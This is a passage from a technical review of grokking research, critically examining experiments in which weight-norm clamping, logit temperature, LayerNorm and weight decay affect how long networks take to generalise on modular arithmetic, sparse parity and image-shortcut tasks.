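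In the freezing experiment, multiplying the weights by 0.9 once, at memorisation, lengthened the median delay by 80 steps. The paper's delay formula predicts that the lower norm would shorten it by about 420 steps. With only three pairs of runs, the uncertainty ranges from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer.

In the clamp study, Truong and colleagues rescaled the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times w_c, and then let training continue freely. The median grokking time stayed within about 15% of the control. Starting the network with smaller weights also did not speed up grokking. But holding the norm fixed throughout training, over the narrower range of 0.90 to 1.15 times w_c, changed the median time by a factor of 7.3.

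After a single rescaling, the norm soon drifts back, because the balance between AdamW's gradient steps and weight decay doesn't depend on where the norm started. The network therefore spends most of the delay at nearly the same norms as before. Rescaling also leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, so the network is no closer to having the right features.

Weight decay can hold the norm low for longer. Truong and colleagues trained networks without clamping the norm, using weight decay λ = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and plotted the grokking time against the norm at generalisation. The networks clamped below w_c fell on the same curve. A low clamp therefore speeds up generalisation about as much as weight decay that leads to the same norm, and the two effects can't be distinguished in this experiment.

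At λ = 0.3, their free networks generalised at a norm of about 63, almost exactly the norm of the clamp at ρ = 1.15. This contradicts their argument that high clamps are different because no weight decay setting reaches such norms. If the delay is inversely proportional to λ, a free network at λ = 0.3 should need roughly 13,600 steps, and the clamped one took 13,426. This rough agreement suggests that weak decay could lengthen the delay largely by leaving the norm high. Testing this would require extending the curve, which includes only λ = 1 and above, to weaker decay.

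### Why LayerNorm weakens the effect

If every number in a vector doubles, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) still gives the same output. Large weights before a LayerNorm therefore don't necessarily produce large scores, and we can infer little about what the network computes from the total weight norm.

In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total weight norm at generalisation varied by 15 to 17% when they changed the amount of training data, while the norm of the final output matrix varied by only 3 to 5%. That matrix comes after the last LayerNorm, so its size still affects the output scores. Holding its norm above the usual value delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two, and clamping earlier parts of the network had a similar effect.

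When LayerNorm was removed, the total norm again had a strong effect. Networks whose norm was free to change generalised at a norm of about 37, and all 16 seeds generalised at every fixed norm tested.

| Held norm | ρ | Median grokking time |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 | 0.85 | 718 |
| 36.9 | 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 42.4 | 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 44.3 | 1.20 | 99,920 |

The exponent is about 15.5, twice that of the MLP, so a norm 10% higher makes the transformer take almost five times as long.

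LayerNorm also complicates the freezing experiment. The appendix to *First-Passage Prediction* describes its one-layer transformer as having LayerNorm. If so, neither exponent applies to that model, and Lyle and colleagues' explanation would be more plausible, because larger weights before a LayerNorm change direction more slowly but do not increase the scores. That would fit the small change of direction in the frozen runs.

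### Changing the scores without changing the norm

Without LayerNorm, the clamp changes both the weight norm and the size of the scores. In the MLP at p = 59, raising the norm by 15% made the scores about 1.44 times as large. This is close to the factor of 1.15³, or 1.52, expected if three matrices in a row each grow by 15%.

Larger scores matter under cross-entropy because they shrink the gradient. The gradient on the correct answer's score is that answer's probability minus 1. Suppose the correct answer's score is 10 higher than each of the other 58. The wrong answers then have a total probability of about 58e^(−10), or 0.0026, which is also the size of the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 1.44 raises the lead to 14.4 and reduces the gradient to about 0.00003, roughly 80 times smaller.

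In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong separated the size of the scores from the weight norm by dividing each score z by an output temperature τ before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a trained weight, so raising it shrinks the scores in the loss without changing the norm.

Truong first raised the held norm from w_c to 1.15w_c, then raised the temperature at the higher norm. The logit scale in the table is the average length of the list of scores after division by τ, measured at generalisation. Each reported time is the median over 12 seeds.

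| Held norm | τ | Logit scale, p = 59 | T_grok, p = 59 | Logit scale, p = 97 | T_grok, p = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_c | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 | 31.7 | 1,775 |
| 1.15w_c | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 | 43.0 | 6,050 |
| 1.15w_c | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 | 35.1 | 3,050 |
| 1.15w_c | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 | 31.5 | 2,188 |
| 1.15w_c | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 | 29.1 | 1,762 |

The higher norm made the networks take 3.4 times as long to grok, and a temperature of 1.7 removed the whole increase. Truong estimated that the temperature needed to restore the original logit scale would reverse 83% of the increase at p = 59 and 89% at p = 97. The networks would still need about 40% and 26% more steps than at the lower norm, so the logit scale explains most but not all of the norm's effect.

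Memorisation took 175 to 250 steps at every temperature, so nearly all the change was in the delay rather than in training speed generally. The runs at p = 59 also show that slow networks don't have larger scores just because they trained for longer. Before division by τ, the logit scale at the higher norm was between 33.9 and 35.5 in every setting, although the grokking times ranged from 3,450 to 12,600 steps.

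Truong also combined four norms with three temperatures. The logit scale alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time. Adding the norm raised this by only one or two percentage points, which Truong takes to mean that the norm carries almost no further information. But the norm accounted for about 60% of the variation that the logit scale left unexplained at p = 59, and about 40% at p = 97.

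How the norm is divided between layers also matters. Truong kept the total at w_c and shifted norm between the embedding table and the output matrix. At p = 59, this changed the grokking time from 4,012 steps to as few as 1,825, while the logit scale stayed nearly constant. Neither the total norm nor the logit scale can explain that difference. The evidence is weaker than that from the temperature experiment, though, because three of the 12 networks in the fastest setting failed to generalise in time.

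### How larger scores could slow learning

AdamW cancels the gradient's overall size, so it isn't obvious why a smaller gradient should slow these networks. In the example above, the gradient shrank 80-fold, but the networks took only 3.4 times as long. One possible cause of the slowdown is that the updates also shrink once the gradients are small compared with ε, the constant in AdamW's divisor. Another is that, as scores grow, the few pairs with the smallest leads come to supply most of the gradient.

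The temperature experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. Barron and colleagues provide some support for the first. They found that, after memorisation, a balance between weight decay and ε limits how large the scores become. Their correction to the softmax also made networks with weight decay grok sooner, which is further evidence that very large scores hold back learning.

Kumar and colleagues also scaled the scores to make training less lazy, and their α is equivalent to 1/τ here. Singh and colleagues later found the opposite trend in transformers trained with AdamW, where networks with larger outputs generalised sooner. The results may not conflict, because the transformers could adjust their norm during training and the clamped MLPs could not.

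The evidence that the norm affects the delay through the logit scale is also weaker in transformers. Truong tested a transformer without LayerNorm at p = 59. Raising the norm by 15% increased the grokking time from 1,238 to 16,112 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 brought it down to 3,462. But the slow networks had a smaller measured logit scale than the fast ones, 165 compared with 208. Truong attributes this to erratic score growth and doesn't estimate how much of the effect the logit scale explains. The experiment shows that temperature affects the delay in a transformer, but it doesn't show that the norm acts through the logit scale.

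### A different result under squared error

Under squared error, the targets set the scale of the logits. The target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so a logit vector that fits perfectly has Euclidean length 1. The measured logit scale stayed close to 1 at p = 59 and around 0.6 at p = 97, and neither the weight norm nor the temperature changed it much. The gradient is proportional to the difference between logit and target, so it doesn't shrink exponentially as the logits grow.

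Raising the norm by 15% still increased the grokking time from 1,175 to 2,225 steps at p = 59 (1.9 times) and from 850 to 1,412 at p = 97 (1.7 times). These increases are about half as large as under cross-entropy, and the logit scale can't explain them.

Temperature also had some effect here. At p = 59, raising it to 1.7 shortened the delay after memorisation from 1,875 to 1,225 steps. At p = 97, most of the change was in memorisation time. Truong doesn't interpret these results, because under squared error the temperature also changes how large the scores have to be before they are divided by it. One possible explanation is that training was less lazy, as in Kumar and colleagues' theory.

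### What remains of the journey to a lower norm

The results of clamping the norm fit the explanation that features can form at many different norms but form faster at low ones. Like the runs with a rising norm, the clamped runs show that a network doesn't have to move from a high-norm solution to a low-norm one before it can generalise, contrary to the original explanation. They also show that the norm affects the timing and doesn't merely accompany the growth of features.

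A falling norm still speeds up generalisation. To measure by how much, Truong trained MLPs freely for 800 steps, then continued training each saved model in four ways. The table gives the median number of further steps before generalisation.

| Norm after step 800 | p = 59 | p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 13% and held | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Free to fall | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
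| Raised by 15% and held | 24,162 | 21,600 |

Letting the norm fall cut the remaining time by about 40% at p = 59 and 70% at p = 97. But networks whose norm was lowered at once and then held were the quickest, so a gradual fall has no special benefit. The experiment also shows that clamping itself doesn't cause the delay, since the last two groups were rescaled in the same way at every step and differed only in the norm at which they were held.

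Howe, whose transformer had no LayerNorm, found a similar pattern with the extra loss that groups pairs by their sum. The speed-up was 8.6 times when the norm was held at 45, and 6.6 times when the networks followed the norm of an ordinary run, with a median of 56. Another method, which weakened the extra loss whenever the norm rose too far, gave a median norm of 57 but a speed-up of only 2.8 times. Networks with nearly the same median norm can therefore learn at quite different speeds, depending on how the experimenter controls the norm.

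The norm also seems to have little influence on which Fourier solution a network learns. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) paired partly trained transformers and gave one network in each pair the other's weight norm, keeping the direction of its own weights. When training resumed with the norm free to change, the grokking time moved only about 30% of the way towards that of the other network. This effect is larger than that of single rescalings in the MLPs, but much smaller than that of a sustained clamp.

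Swapping the direction, by contrast, made the network's final frequencies more like those of the network that supplied the direction, in all 20 swaps across addition and multiplication. A random direction at the same angle did not have this effect. The direction of the weights therefore contains much of the future solution before the network generalises, while the norm mainly affects how long that solution takes to develop.

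## Does the account hold for other tasks?

Nearly all the experiments so far used modular addition, but the Norm-Hierarchy Transition framework is meant to cover any task in which a shortcut needs larger weights than a structured solution. The tests outside addition used multiplication, a puzzle about strings of bits, and photographs.

### Modular multiplication

In the March delay-law experiments, Truong and colleagues replaced a + b with a × b and kept the same transformer and settings. They trained five networks at each of four primes, and all 20 memorised their training pairs and later generalised. The last two columns below show the values of (1/γ) × log(V_mem/V_post), first with the rate for weight decay alone and then with the contraction rate measured in these runs.

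| p | V_mem | V_post | Measured delay | Formula, γ = 2ηλ | Formula, measured γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 10,431 | 257 | 4,280 | 1,850 | 2,060 |
| 67 | 9,337 | 305 | 4,040 | 1,710 | 2,010 |
| 89 | 8,859 | 388 | 3,440 | 1,560 | 1,980 |
| 97 | 9,622 | 394 | 3,320 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

At p = 97, the delay for multiplication was 3.5 times the 950 steps measured for addition. The larger log norm ratio predicts a much smaller increase, although Truong and colleagues write that it directly predicts this one. V_mem is 2.2 times as large as for addition, but the logarithm of V_mem/V_post rises only from 2.64 to 3.20, which would make the delay 21% longer at the same contraction rate. The norm also fell slightly faster in the multiplication runs, which reduces the predicted increase to about 9%. For the logarithm alone to make the delay 3.5 times as long, V_mem would have to be about 10,000 times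 V_post, but it was 24 times V_post.

It is also unclear why V_mem was so large. Truong and colleagues suggest that multiplication tables have a richer structure and take more weight to memorise. But apart from products with 0, a multiplication table is an addition table for exponents with the symbols relabelled. So 9,216 of the 9,409 entries should be about as hard to memorise as an addition table of that size.

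Some other difference between the runs may be responsible. Truong and colleagues found a similarly large V_mem and a similarly long delay in their May runs on addition at p = 97, so neither is specific to multiplication. The multiplication runs follow the same sequence as addition, with memorisation, a falling norm and late generalisation, but they are evidence against the formula for the timing.

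Composing permutations is less similar to modular addition. Truong and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Alper Yıldırım fixed the length of a transformer's internal vectors and output matrix. On addition modulo 113, this made networks generalise up to about 22 times sooner, and without weight decay they skipped the memorising stage. On permutations of five objects, the same constraint did not speed up generalisation. Truong and colleagues suggest that the general solution for permutations may not have a smaller norm than memorising, but they don't measure either norm. If they are right, the norm account can't explain why weight decay helped so much in the experiments of Power and colleagues, who used the same task.

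### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a string of n bits and the answer depends on only k of them. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the relevant bits are the second, fifth and ninth, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0 whatever the other bits are. The network has to learn which bits matter, and this is hard because any two of the three relevant bits give no information about the answer without the third.

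Networks can grok sparse parity. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found that a small group of neurons grew rapidly in norm and came to dominate the network's predictions, while the other neurons slowly shrank. The total norm could therefore rise or fall as the network switched solutions, depending on which group's norm changed more.

In March, Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP on parities of three bits, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. None of the 15 runs showed a delay.

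| n | Delay | V at memorisation | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 141 | 231 |
| 30 | 0 | 112 | 220 |
| 40 | −120 | 116 | 202 |

With 40 bits, the networks reached the threshold on unseen examples 120 steps before they reached it on the training examples, on average.

Truong and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. They prove that a delay requires V_mem to be larger than V_post, and here the norm ended higher than it was at memorisation. But the proof assumes the norm can only fall after memorisation, apart from noise. In these runs V grew by 64 to 97% despite strong weight decay, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The comparison also needs the final norm, which is available only once the outcome is known.

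The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that the network had abundant data and found the rule without first building a lookup table. Delays on arithmetic nearly disappear too when data are plentiful. The feature-formation account also predicts no delay in that case, so these runs don't favour either account.

In June, Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on sparse parity and did observe a delay. They didn't report the number of bits or training examples, so it is unclear why the result differs from the March runs. The most likely cause is the amount of data, given the explanation offered for those earlier runs.

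In sparse parity, as in addition, the learning rate had little effect on the norm at which the networks generalised. Across a fourfold range of learning rates, that norm changed by about 3%, while the grokking time changed about fourfold. Unlike in addition, the norm also changed with the amount of training data, so sparse parity has no single norm at which networks generalise, even at a fixed weight decay.

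Truong and colleagues then clamped the norm at different values. At both high and low clamps, the networks took about as long to generalise as freely trained networks whose weight decay led to the same norm. The researchers think this means the account only partly transfers to parity, because they had argued that on addition no weight decay setting reaches the norms of the high clamps. They suggest that parity has many general solutions spread over a range of norms, whereas addition has practically just one, but they haven't tested this.

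The two tasks may be more alike than that, since addition networks trained at λ = 0.3 reached the norm set by one of the high clamps. The parity result also fits the norm account fairly well. If clamping the norm at some value has the same effect as choosing the weight decay that leads to it, weight decay probably affects the timing mainly through the norm.

### Photographs with coloured borders

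Truong and Truong tested the wider framework on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They assigned each class a colour and drew a border four pixels wide around each training picture. The border had its class's colour with a chosen probability and a random wrong colour otherwise, so a network could use it as a shortcut instead of recognising the object. To measure how much the network relied on the border, they tested it on pictures without borders, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

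With a six-layer convolutional network and λ = 0.1, clean accuracy after 200 passes through the data depended strongly on how reliable the border was.

| Border matches the class | Training pictures with a misleading border | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 58.5% |
| 100% | none | 10.2% |

Truong and Truong take this as support, reasoning that a more reliable border widens the norm gap and so makes the shortcut harder to leave. But in the first three rows, a network that uses only the border gets some training pictures wrong, so the training loss pushes it to use the objects, with or without weight decay.

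The framework requires both the border and the object to fit every training picture. This is true only in the last row, where the network never left the shortcut. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, because weight decay alone could have shrunk the squared norm about 50-fold during the run at these settings. A wider norm gap should also make weight decay favour the objects more strongly. The result would make more sense if the shortcut had the smaller norm, which is plausible because recognising a colour probably takes smaller weights than recognising a cat. The paper reports only the total norm, which isn't enough to tell whether this is so.

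### Weight decay and the three regimes

Truong and Truong also looked for the framework's three regimes by varying weight decay, with the border matching in 95% of the training pictures.

| Regime | λ | Squared norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001–0.01 | grows to 5,000–14,000 | 58–69% |
| Intermediate | 0.05–0.3 | peaks, then falls by up to 22% | 55–58% |
| Strong | 0.5–1 | falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

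The norm behaved as expected, but the accuracy did not. Clean accuracy was highest under weak decay, where the network should have kept relying on the border. (A figure caption in the paper places the peak, about 58%, in the intermediate regime, which contradicts the numbers in the text.) In the weak regime, decay could have removed at most a third of the squared norm over the whole run, and the norm grew. These networks therefore learned to recognise objects without the fall in norm that is supposed to cause this.

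The prediction that the delay would be proportional to 1/λ also failed. The paper reports a correlation of −0.43, which has the wrong sign if it compares the delay with 1/λ, as the description suggests. This wasn't a clean test, though, because the formula assumes a constant learning rate, and the rate fell from 0.001 to 0.00001 during training. When the learning rate is falling, a delay that starts later lasts longer at the same λ.

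The falling learning rate η also makes the norm curves hard to interpret. Under AdamW with weight decay λ, the squared norm settles at a value roughly proportional to η/λ, so lowering η can make the norm peak and then fall even if the network's solution stays the same.

### The same fall in norm with different results

Truong and Truong repeated the border test with ResNet-18, a larger image network, and compared two kinds of normalisation. BatchNorm rescales each feature using its average and spread over a batch of pictures, while GroupNorm uses the average and spread of groups of features within one picture. At λ = 0.1, the squared norm fell by 66% with BatchNorm and 67% with GroupNorm. Clean accuracy was 78.1% with BatchNorm, 50.5% with GroupNorm and 69.8% without normalisation.

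They conclude that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient for leaving the shortcut. It doesn't seem to be necessary, because with BatchNorm at λ = 0.01, clean accuracy reached 73.9% although the norm fell by only 4%. To explain the poor result with GroupNorm, they argue that BatchNorm puts extra decay pressure on highly variable features, which they assume carry the border colour. They report no measurement of those features, and they trained each variant with only one seed.

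ResNet-18 gives the best image evidence for an intermediate regime. Without normalisation, clean accuracy rose from 60.0% at λ = 0.01 to 69.8% at λ = 0.1, then fell to 49.5% at λ = 1. The pattern with BatchNorm was similar but weaker. However, moderate regularisation often gives the best test accuracy even when a network has no shortcut to unlearn.

### Smiling faces and birds

The other two image tests used shortcuts found in more realistic pictures. Both measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of pictures where the network does worst. A network that relies on a shortcut should do badly on the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

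CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network had to tell whether a person was smiling, and could have used blond hair as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% at λ = 0.001, 88.0% at λ = 0.1 and 87.0% at λ = 1, so intermediate decay brought no gain. Average accuracy was only two or three points higher in each case, so the network apparently relied little on hair colour. This makes CelebA a weak test of how networks abandon shortcuts.

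Waterbirds is a harder test. Its pictures show water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training pictures. Truong and Truong tried six strengths of weight decay from 0.0001 to 1. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 7 and 9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks were mostly relying on the background. This was true even at λ = 1, where the squared norm fell by 56% from its peak.

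### Can anyone check for clean norm separation in advance?

Truong and Truong explain these failures by a condition they call *clean norm separation*. It requires some quantity φ, computed from the weights, with three properties:

- φ is 1 for every shortcut solution and 0 for every structured one.
- Close to the set of fitted solutions, φ consistently rises or consistently falls with the squared norm.
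- During training, φ drops from 1 to 0 quickly compared with the length of the delay.

It should be possible to tell from the weight norm which solution the network is using, and the switch between solutions should be sharp. The researchers expect the delay formula to work on tasks that meet both conditions, and at most the general pattern of the norm to carry over to other tasks. They also report a separation score S for each task but give no formula for it.

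| Task | S | Predictions counted as confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | about 1.0 | 6 of 6 |
| CIFAR-10 with borders | 0.5–0.7 | 5 of 6 |
| Waterbirds | about 0 | 1 of 4 in the text, 2 of 6 in the summary table |
| CelebA | −0.11 | 4 of 6 |

As defined, the condition can't be checked before the outcome is known. The third property describes the switch itself, so checking it requires watching the network switch. If the network never leaves the shortcut, φ never drops, and the condition fails automatically. According to the paper, the framework correctly predicted the lack of improvement on Waterbirds because S was about zero. That would be a prediction only if S had come from something other than the runs being predicted.

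An experimenter could test the norm ordering beforehand by training one set of networks on grey pictures with coloured borders, where only the shortcut works, and another on pictures with random borders, where only the objects help. Comparing the weight norms the two sets need for equally confident answers would show which solution weight decay favours. Varma and colleagues did something similar for addition when they trained separate networks to memorise and to generalise.

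The counts of confirmed predictions don't help much either. Truong and Truong write that the framework's predictive power declines gradually as S falls, but CelebA has the lowest S and twice as many confirmed predictions as Waterbirds. They also give two different counts for Waterbirds, partly because their summary table includes the three norm regimes as confirmed, although they report in the text that there is no clear intermediate regime at λ = 0.1.

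Several of the confirmed predictions are also weak or doubtful. One is that stronger weight decay leads to a smaller final norm, which almost any theory would predict. For CelebA, the paper counts a steady fall in worst-group accuracy as a success, although intermediate decay was supposed to help. Another prediction, that the output layer shrinks faster than the first layer, held on CIFAR-10, where the output layer's norm fell 45% from its peak and the first layer's fell 31%. The paper lists this prediction as confirmed on CelebA too, but there stronger decay raised the ratio of the output layer's norm to the first layer's from 0.65 to 2.33, which means the output layer shrank less.

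### Emergent abilities in language models

Truong and Truong don't test their conjecture about emergent abilities, that the norm gap shrinks as language models grow. But they list four predictions that they say researchers could check on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The norm ratio should fall with model size, stronger weight decay should let smaller models acquire an ability, the weight norm should peak and fall before the ability appears, and abilities with clean norm separation should appear most sharply. The first two would be the more informative tests. The third could hold whether or not a new ability is about to appear, because language models usually train with a learning rate that falls towards the end, so their norm could peak and fall for the same reason as in the CIFAR-10 runs.
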